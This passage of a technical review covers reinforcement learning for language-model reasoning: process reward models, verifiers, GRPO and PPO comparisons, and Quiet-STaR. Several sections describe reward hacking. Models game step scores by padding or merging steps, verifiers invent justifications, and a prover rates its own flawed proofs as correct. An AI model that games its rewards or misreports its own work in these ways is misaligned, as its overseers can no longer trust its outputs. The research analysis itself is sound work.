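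To fix this, they kept a solution only when the completions and the judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the rest worked as well as the judge's labels for finding mistakes. In *Athena* (2025), labels from a weak completer were 78.2% accurate and labels from a strong one were 83.4% accurate, but where the two agreed, accuracy rose to 94.1%. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that automatic step labels can still lag behind those from people or judging models.

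### V-STaR and step scores that come free

Outcome labels had meanwhile become more useful. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) ran the usual loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning for three rounds, sampling 16 solutions per problem each time, and kept the incorrect solutions to train a verifier. Each later round gave the verifier harder examples, because a better model makes subtler mistakes.

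The verifier learns by DPO from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. Three right and five wrong solutions make 15 pairs. If V is the verifier, itself a language model, and G is the fine-tuned model it started from, training raises the score

β × log[V(solution | problem) / G(solution | problem)]

of the right solution relative to the wrong one, where β is a constant. The verifier does not take part in training the generator. At test time it ranks the generator's solutions.

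To measure how well it ranks, Hosseini and colleagues adapted the pass@k estimate. Sort N solutions from the highest score to the lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if solution i is correct. Then

best-of-k = Σᵢ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ / C(N, k).

Each term is the chance that solution i is the top-ranked one in a random group of k. Suppose four solutions, ranked from best to worst, are wrong, right, right and wrong. Best-of-2 is 50%, while pass@2 is 83%. The 33-point gap comes from pairs that contain a right solution but in which the verifier ranked a wrong one higher.

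V-STaR improved on earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of those methods gave a single answer while V-STaR chose from 64 candidates, so the larger gains partly come from extra computation at test time.

A score of this form can also be split into step scores. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, and the part from one step's tokens can serve as that step's reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained reward models of this kind on outcome labels alone. They beat a Math-Shepherd-style baseline with less than 1/38 of its training data, and adding step labels did not improve them further. PRIME, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), keeps updating such a reward model on the policy's latest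 attempts during reinforcement learning.

### How models exploit step rewards

A grader that only ranks finished attempts can make occasional mistakes without much harm, but using its score as the reward trains the model to produce whatever the grader overrates.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow each action. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that summing rewards this way made training with a PRM collapse almost immediately. In one attempt, the model wrote three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, and then six solution steps that contained mistakes. The update made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Summing also favors longer solutions. Ten sound steps with a reward of 0.9 each add up to 9, while three add up to 2.7, even if both solutions are right.

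Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so an attempt's value is the score of its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its reward, and later steps receive nothing. In both solutions above the worst step scores 0.9, so padding gains nothing. With this change, training on PRM rewards matched training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

The model still learned to exploit the step scores, such as by writing the whole solution as one step or writing no steps at all. The study's best 7-billion-parameter model also used checked answers for a tenth of its training. But long, repetitive attempts that happened to pass the answer check could ruin a training run within five updates.

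Much of this cheating is possible because the model decides where one step ends and the next begins. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct, and so the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Another reward led it to put everything into a single step. Lightman and colleagues had divided solutions at line breaks, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at blank lines, but neither a line break nor a blank line necessarily marks the end of a unit of reasoning.

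Dividing the text by content should make this harder. *StepWiser* (2025) groups reasoning into coherent chunks before judging it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has the grader split a proof until each piece is one minimal deduction. Any piece the grader cannot justify remains unresolved.

The problem hardly arises in Lean, where each step is a tactic that a program checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks something similar outside formal proof, using programmed checks on individual operations. It objects that PRMs bring back the exploitable learned judge that answer checking had removed. A more modest precaution is to count step quality only after the outcome check has passed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method that does this for code, rewarding good reasoning only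 if the finished program is correct.

### Graders that reason before they judge

The verifiers described so far output a number. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the verifier writes a critique and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques, so a harder check can use more computation.

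In one problem, two streaming services cost \$10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The sample solution gave the total as \$8, and a conventional verifier scored it 0.999. A verifier that wrote a critique before scoring used the word "each" to calculate the correct total, \$16, and its averaged score for the solution was 0.0015. On GSM8K, using written critiques to choose among another model's solutions raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also helped on MATH, where accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

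A model that had seen a reference solution wrote the critiques used for training, and the solution was then left out of the verifier's prompt. STaR's rationalization uses the same method. Here too, filtering by the final verdict is weak by itself, since a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and trains a verifier to imitate a copy of itself that can see the reference solution.

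Such graders matter most for proofs in ordinary language, which often have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted flawed ones. Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs to train the verifier, and its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the expert's.

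This still let a verifier predict the right low score and invent the reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy on the proof scores.

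The proof-writing model had a similar fault. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore has two parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment × quality of critique).

A model that produces a fatally flawed proof scores up to 0.24 if it reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. It scores 1 for a sound proof that it correctly rates as sound. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix problems before finishing.

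As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier had to improve too. For each new proof, the system generated many critiques and had the second grading model confirm or reject the problems they raised. The system labeled a proof correct if no problem was confirmed. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded both sets of proofs. These results took heavy computation at test time, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision.

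### Dead end or return

The case against step grading is strongest where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts while developing R1. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing PRMs generalise poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to act as critics. Step labels may also be unnecessary. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues learned much of the information in step labels from outcomes alone, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes language models that acquired a similar ability through reinforcement learning.

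Defenders can reply that the failures came from how developers used the scores. Cheng and colleagues trained successfully with a PRM by taking the minimum of the step scores, and they needed fewer training steps than with answer checks. Research has also continued. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains one reward model on both step and outcome labels. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) derives step labels from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

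DeepSeekMath-V2, which comes from a company that had given up on PRMs, doesn't fit neatly into either outcome or process supervision. Its reward arrives once per attempt, as an outcome reward does, but depends on whether the reasoning is sound. The grading of reasoning has therefore returned, now done by a model that itself reasons. Giving every step a separate reward has a much weaker record. The direct comparisons of step rewards with other rewards in *Math-Shepherd* and *Stop Summation* used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they are little guide to what a leading lab would gain, and they can't be used to test the guess that OpenAI trained o1 with a PRM.

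## Policy-gradient training and what it adds to filtering

Filtering makes a model's correct attempts more likely and discards the wrong ones, while policy-gradient methods learn from both. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. If such methods can do something that filtering can't, that may be what STaR and its successors lacked.

### REINFORCE with a baseline

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, in 1992. The model writes an attempt y, a verifier gives it a reward r, and the update moves the model's parameters along r × ∇log p(y), the direction that makes y more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong attempt contributes nothing, as in STaR's filter. To make wrong attempts less likely, REINFORCE can subtract a baseline b from every reward:

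(r − b) × ∇log p(y).

The difference r − b is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

The baseline, a constant b, leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and ∇log p(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples. Multiplying it by b still gives an average of zero.

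The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose every attempt's gradient is about the same size and the model solves a problem with probability P. The average squared size of one attempt's contribution is then proportional to P with rewards of 1 and 0, and to P(1 − P) if the baseline is P. The baseline therefore reduces this average by 90% on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but by only 10% on one it solves 10% of the time.

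### PPO: a value network and a limit on each update

Sampling is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch of attempts. The REINFORCE formula is exact only for the first step, because after that the model differs from the one that wrote the attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = p(token | text so far) / p_old(token | text so far),

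where p_old is the model that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A],

where A is the token's advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The ratio is an importance weight of the kind that STaR left out, applied one token at a time.

Clipping limits how far a single batch can move the model. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it. If the token's advantage is positive, PPO stops raising the probability once it reaches 12%, and if the advantage is negative, PPO stops lowering it at 8%. PPO uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which lets training undo a bad step. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 5%, the unclipped term is smaller, so the update can still raise the probability.

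The advantages come from a value network, a second model that reads the text so far and predicts the final reward. An ORM makes much the same prediction partway through a solution. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over one line of algebra, the tokens in that line can get a negative advantage even though the real reward arrives only at the end. Another method subtracts the prediction from the final reward, which relies less on the value network but is noisier. PPO usually blends the two methods with a formula called generalized advantage estimation.

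PPO for language models usually subtracts β × log[p(token)/p_ref(token)] from the reward, where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The average of this log-ratio over the model's own text is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_ref, so the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

The value network is often about as large as the model itself, and it has to learn alongside it. In its *DeepSeekMath* paper of 2024, DeepSeek replaced it with an average. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and gives attempt i the advantage

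Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage, so GRPO gives up the value network's attempt to tell good lines from bad ones. In return, it roughly halves the memory and computation needed, according to Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*. The full objective is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ] − β × KL(p, p_ref),

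where the inner sum covers the tokens of attempt i and |yᵢ| is their number. The clipped term is the same as in PPO, and the KL penalty is now a separate term instead of part of the reward.

Dividing by length means that if two wrong attempts have the same advantage but one is four times as long, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. Chaudhry cites work that found a resulting bias toward longer outputs, especially wrong ones. Some of the growth in output length during GRPO training may therefore come from the formula. Later versions average over all the tokens in a batch instead.

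### Eight attempts, two correct

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The table shows the weight each rule gives to ∇log p(y) for each attempt, and what happens when all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong.

| Rule | Each of 2 correct | Each of 6 wrong | If all 8 are wrong | If all 8 are correct |
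|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean makes the weights in a group sum to zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO's weights when rewards are 1 or 0. If a fraction q of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − q)/q) and each wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). In a group of eight, a single success gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

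On average, filtering and mean subtraction update the model in the same direction. An attempt's own reward makes up one eighth of the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes one eighth of its signal. The other seven rewards are independent of that attempt, so they act as a constant baseline and their contribution averages out to zero. Averaged over many groups, the mean-subtracted update is therefore 7/8 of the filtered one. With a fresh batch and a single step, lowering the probability of failures makes the estimate of the update less noisy but doesn't change its expected direction.

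GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts relative to the others, while leaving the average direction for any one problem unchanged. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each rule maximises. Weighting correct attempts 1 and incorrect attempts 0 maximises P, the probability of a correct answer. Filtering that averages over only the correct attempts maximises approximately log P, as in the EM account of ReST-EM. GRPO maximises approximately 2 arcsin √P. The slope of each function shows how heavily the rule weights a given rise in P.

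| Success rate P | Maximising P | Maximising log P | Maximising 2 arcsin √P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

These figures assume very large groups. With eight attempts per problem, the weight in the third column can't exceed 8 and the weight in the fourth can't exceed 2.65, because a problem the model rarely solves usually yields no correct attempt.

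Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to P itself. All of them reach their maximum when the model always answers correctly, so they liken the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for a classifier. However, the choice may matter when training stops before that point. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient of log P equals the gradient of pass@1 plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3 and so on, so maximising log P also favours solving a problem at least once in many tries. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on this objective. In a maze task with graded rewards, this method beat GRPO, whose best-of-32 result had collapsed by the end of training.

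### Several steps on an old batch

Expert iteration often makes several passes over a batch of samples. This works fairly well with filtering because fine-tuning can at most raise a correct attempt's probability to 1, where its log-probability is 0. Giving a wrong attempt a negative weight has no such limit, since its log-probability can fall indefinitely. A method that learns from failures therefore needs fresh samples or a safeguard such as clipping.

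Clipping can also help filtering. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on problems from a set of about 860,000. They sampled four attempts per problem from the current model and took more than one training step on each batch. They tested plain filtering, which they call RAFT, and filtering with PPO's ratio and clipping. They also ran REINFORCE with the same ratio and clipping, using rewards of +1 and −1. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

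| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtering | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtering with ratio and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training with the probability ratio but without clipping did worse than training with neither. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed both from GRPO in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, and their models did about as well or slightly better. The two results are compatible because their simplified method draws its samples from the current model, so the ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip.

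### Expert iteration against PPO on Llama-2

Six months before o1, the evidence favoured expert iteration over PPO, the more complex method. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, using Llama-2 models already fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. It stopped when accuracy levelled off, after two rounds. PPO sampled four solutions per problem and continued training the fine-tuned model.

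| Training | 7B, single answer | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, single answer | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |
| PPO, also rewarding steps that match a reference | 43% | 71% | 50% | 81% |
| PPO, guided by an ORM | 46% | 79% | 51% | 83% |
| PPO, ORM rewards at intermediate steps | 46% | 76% | 51% | 83% |

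Denser rewards did not help. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution made results slightly worse, probably because it encouraged the model to copy that solution instead of finding others.

When training started from the pretrained models, with two worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on human solutions, expert iteration and PPO scored nearly the same on GSM8K. Expert iteration reached 31% at 7B and 40% at 13B, and PPO reached 32% and 41%. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration scored much higher than PPO, with 58% against 44% at 7B and 69% against 51% at 13B.

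Starting from the fine-tuned model, PPO peaked after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements forced smaller batches and slower sampling. In a test starting from the pretrained model, cutting expert iteration to four samples per problem made it as sample-efficient as PPO on GSM8K, but lowered its score by a few percentage points.

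Havrilla and colleagues were struck by how little pass@96 differed between methods. The 7B scores in the table range from 71% to 80%, but a model trained on the human solutions for only half as long reached 76%, even though its single-answer accuracy was 36%. Further fine-tuning made the model more accurate but its solutions less varied, and reinforcement learning mostly restored the variety. They concluded that the models hardly explored beyond what they had learned from pretraining and human solutions. If every method learns from the same small set of solutions, a more elaborate algorithm can add little.

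They also suggested that PPO's strengths don't matter much here. PPO does well in environments where an action can have random consequences, but in text generation the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. PPO's clipping and KL penalty also limit how far the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, but an answer key has few errors to exploit.

The result depends on how well each method is set up. Math-Shepherd's PPO runs, for example, had beaten rejection sampling on GSM8K a few months earlier, but that baseline used a single round of filtering, while Havrilla and colleagues repeated theirs. PPO is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama-2, it collapsed after about a hundred updates without a substantial KL penalty, and high sampling temperatures often made it collapse when training started from the pretrained model. With newer models, developers often use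 a very small penalty or none.

### Early speed and later stagnation

Xiong and colleagues found almost no difference in final accuracy between clipped filtering and GRPO. Filtering improved faster at first, but after about 100 iterations it slowed sharply and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown coincided with a collapse in entropy, which left the model trying few different approaches. When the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in one batch, entropy stayed higher and filtering kept improving for longer.

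Groups in which every attempt is correct probably contribute to the collapse. Filtering still gives each of those eight attempts a weight of 1, which makes them more likely and all other outputs less likely, including correct solutions the model didn't generate. GRPO makes no update for such a group.

Groups in which every attempt is wrong caused the opposite problem for REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. When the model almost never solves a problem, the true gradient of P is close to zero, so lowering the probability of eight arbitrary failures adds almost nothing but noise. Of the changes Xiong and colleagues made to REINFORCE, dropping these groups gave the largest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mostly from ignoring all-wrong groups. But subtracting the group mean also gives these groups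 a weight of zero, and that change alone did not raise the reward, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

### What wrong answers contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one model only on its correct attempts, each with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. The models turned out quite different, though in theory the choice should matter little. The chances of a right and a wrong answer sum to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second, and with fresh samples both methods have the same average gradient. These are the results on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

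| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct attempts at one tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% |

The model that never trained on a correct solution scored within a point of the model trained with GRPO when given a single attempt, and scored higher than it when given many. The model trained only on correct attempts scored lower than the untrained model at pass@8 and above.

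Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at single tokens. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 50%, "7" a probability of 30% and "2" a probability of 15%, with the rest spread over many other tokens. If it writes "6" and the answer is wrong, the update lowers the score of "6" and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so "7" gains twice as much as "2" and very unlikely tokens gain almost nothing. The model therefore shifts toward its next most likely tokens. If "6" leads to a right answer, the update raises it and lowers every alternative, including any that would have led to a different correct solution. Training on mistakes also stops once the model no longer makes them, whereas training on successes continues on problems the model can already solve reliably.

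A second experiment used Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. Training on wrong attempts alone raised its MATH score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scored with thinking on. Training on correct attempts alone did not improve the score. Here the wrong attempts helped the model use an ability it already had, which is easier than learning a new one. However, training on wrong attempts alone made performance decline after several hundred steps, while the mixture in the last row of the table did not.

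Carrino and colleagues trained each of three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight attempts per problem. They call negative feedback essential, but their results strongly support this for only one of the models.

| GSM8K accuracy | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 50.9% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 35.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
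| Filtering | 14.1% | 67.0% | 41.8% |
| REINFORCE with raw rewards | 44.7% | 63.6% | 41.1% |

The smallest model got worse without negative feedback, while the other two lost little or nothing compared with full GRPO. Carrino and colleagues describe their filter as keeping the best-scoring of eight attempts at each problem, so if all eight are wrong, the model trains on a wrong answer. That would hurt a weak model most, and may explain part of the smallest model's fall to 14.1%.

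*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, so it trains a separate model to write plausible but incorrect solutions. How much weight to give right and wrong answers seems to depend on the task. Zhu and colleagues improved their results by giving correct attempts less weight, whereas *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on models that recommend items to users, reports that giving wrong attempts less weight stabilised training. Correct attempts were rare in that setting, so the models learned from them inefficiently under GRPO, and the developers afterwards used rejection sampling to combine the successes of several specialist models in one model.

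### How fresh the samples need to be

Chaudhry also found a clear gap between filtering and GRPO after training Qwen3-4B on problems that apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers and ask for a count, sum or similar result. Filtering drew all its samples from the base model at the start, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry tried 27 settings for filtering and only one for GRPO.

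On 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%, while filtering left it almost unchanged at 66.9%. In two more comparisons, each with 100 problems and equal numbers of samples for both methods, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. Most of its gain came from hard problems. After training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the GRPO-trained model solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% for the base model and at most 30% with filtering.

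Chaudhry then extended filtering to three rounds in total, drawing new samples from the latest model each time. This raised filtering's score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap with GRPO. The remaining difference could come from learning from failures, from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, from GRPO's higher learning rate or from its extra samples, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The 3.2-point gain is also not much larger than the 2.3-point change Chaudhry found when retesting the same model on a different machine.

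Choosing problems of the right difficulty did not explain the gap either. GRPO skips groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, so in effect it selects its training problems. The share of such groups grew from just over a quarter at the start of training to about two thirds at the end. But filtering did not improve when it used only problems that the base model sometimes solved.

Chaudhry found a gap of 8 to 11 points, and Xiong and colleagues found one of less than a point. The two findings are compatible because Xiong and colleagues' filter resampled from the current model for every batch and drew on thousands of times as many problems. Together, the results suggest that using up-to-date samples matters more than the choice between filtering and GRPO. Repeated expert iteration already refreshed its samples, but only a handful of times, while policy-gradient training does so hundreds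 of times.

The model family affects the size of the gains more consistently than it affects which method wins. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 beat plain filtering on Qwen and lost to it on Llama, but clipped filtering came close to GRPO on both. Chaudhry's results also agree with Havrilla and colleagues' findings on exploration. GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but with 64 attempts it solved about 96% of a set of test problems, compared with 98% for the base model.

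None of these comparisons used a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and those from 2025 and 2026 used at most 7 billion. They do suggest where filtering alone would cause trouble in a larger run. A method that gains quickly for 100 iterations and then stalls is adequate for the short training runs of 2022 and 2023, but not for a run of thousands of steps, where the model has to keep finding new solutions to learn from.

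## Quiet-STaR: learning to think while predicting ordinary text

STaR, expert iteration and GRPO all need problems with checkable answers, and any collection of such problems covers only some kinds of reasoning. In March 2024, six months before o1, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik et al., 2024) instead used web pages to train a model to reason. The idea was that most text leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. For example, a proof skips steps, and a reader who fills them in can better predict the next line. A thought is therefore useful if it makes the following text easier to predict, so that text can be used in place of a checkable answer.

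Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thinking before it predicts, because it would already give every continuation the right probability. Real models are far from perfect, and breaking a hard prediction into smaller steps can help them.

### Think, talk, learn

In the **think** step, the model writes a thought, typically 8 to 16 tokens long, after every token of a 256-token passage. Learned markers open and close each thought. Both markers begin training with the embedding of a dash, which writers often use for a pause.

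Writing 256 thoughts one after another would be very slow, so Quiet-STaR writes them in parallel. A single pass of a language model predicts the next token at every position in a passage, so one pass can add a token to every thought. An attention mask, which controls what the model can use at each position, keeps the thoughts separate. When the model extends a thought, it can use only that thought's earlier tokens and the passage up to where the thought began.

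**Talk.** The model then predicts the next token both with and without the thought. A small network called the mixing head chooses a weight w, and the combined score for each possible token is

w × (score with the thought) + (1 − w) × (score without it).

At first, the thoughts make predictions worse because the model has never seen text interrupted this way. The mixing head reduces this effect while the model learns to write better thoughts.

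**Learn.** REINFORCE makes the helpful thoughts more likely. If Tⱼ is a thought after position j, and p is the combined prediction, the reward is

rⱼ = log p(next n tokens | text so far, Tⱼ) − average of the same quantity over all thoughts sampled at position j.

Suppose the model samples two thoughts, and the real continuation has a log-probability of −4 after the first and −6 after the second. The average is −5, so the rewards are +1 and −1. Scoring several tokens makes the reward depend less on the exact next word. Scoring more than one token ahead added 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 on GSM8K, but scoring more than two ahead added nothing further.

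The baseline is a group average, as in GRPO. But Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they dropped the negative rewards, though they note that this may bias the result. In the example, the model therefore learns only from the first thought. Dropping the negative rewards makes Quiet-STaR more like filtering again, except that a thought counts for more the further it is above average.

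Training stability was a problem throughout. If the mixing head gives a thought no weight, even a perfect thought receives no reward, and the value of a thought keeps changing as the mixing head learns. For this reason, early experiments with methods that learn a value function, as PPO does, were not promising. Removing the mixing head and always predicting from the thought also failed, because the model learned not to use its thoughts.

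### Better answers without practice questions

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of web pages. They then tested it on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without training it on either benchmark.

| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Quiet-STaR on general web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Quiet-STaR on mathematical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

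The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer without writing out a solution. When it wrote out solutions, thinking silently before each token raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight solutions from 40.6% to 47.7%. That test used only 128 problems, so the gain is about nine problems. Training directly on a task still worked much better where it was possible. STaR had reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA with a smaller, older model.

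Longer thoughts gave consistently larger gains. The thoughts made little difference to the average token, since completing "run" with "ning" takes no reflection, but they helped much more with tokens that were hard to predict. In one passage about making magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the chemical equation in its thought, which made it easier to predict that the next step was to heat the metal. Other thoughts contained no reasoning. For example, before a sentence calling one half of a proof the "trickiest for students", the model's thought was a rough guess at that phrase, "to be the more difficult".

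Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, repeated the experiment and got similar gains on Mistral 7B, then larger ones on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B. They also put the original training text at only 0.2 million tokens. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. The model more likely learned to make better use of what it already knew. In both studies, accuracy on the test questions eventually fell as training continued, and in the repeat it peaked at around 100 steps. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the model began using its thoughts for other things because nothing in the training tied them to these tasks.

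### The cost of thinking at every token

Extra computation might help a model regardless of what it writes in its thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on pause tokens, which give a model an extra step of computation without letting it write anything. Pause tokens raised another model's CommonsenseQA score only from 26.9% to 28.8%, lowered its GSM8K score, and usually did more harm as their number increased. This suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, but the two experiments used different models, and the pause-token models were fine-tuned on the tasks.

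Generating a thought at every token also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues measured how long Mistral 7B took to produce its first token after reading a 256-token prompt, and its average accuracy on four sets of questions. Their own method starts with 16-token thoughts and shortens them in stages. The final stage trains the model to predict as well without thoughts as it did with them.

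| Mistral 7B | Thought tokens | Time to first token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.028 s | 32.0% |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.738 s | 39.2% |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 s | 34.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 s | 41.7% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | none | 0.028 s | 41.0% |

The final model beats the original Quiet-STaR and runs 26 times as fast. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, it scored 54.4%, compared with 57.5% for the original method with 16-token thoughts. Mistral evidently keeps most of the benefit without any thinking at test time, whereas o1's answers depend on its long chain of thought.

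Quiet-STaR shares the central step of o1-style training, rewarding a model's own sampled thoughts. But a 16-token thought is long enough to recall a formula and far too short to try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. Quiet-STaR also trains on web pages, where thinking helps little at most positions, whereas developers of reasoning models choose problems that are hard but solvable.

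The reward may also be a weaker guide. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* that a model can exploit it by writing the target token in its thought. The mask hides that token, so the model has to guess it, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning, as with STaR on multiple-choice questions.

### Longer thoughts about ordinary text

In 2025, several groups returned to the idea with much longer thoughts. Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft, treated next-token prediction as a problem with a checkable answer. The model could write up to about 8,000 tokens before predicting the next token of the text, and it received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They trained it with GRPO, comparing eight attempts at each position. To avoid wasting computation on easy tokens, they used a small model to find positions where the next token was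 uncertain.

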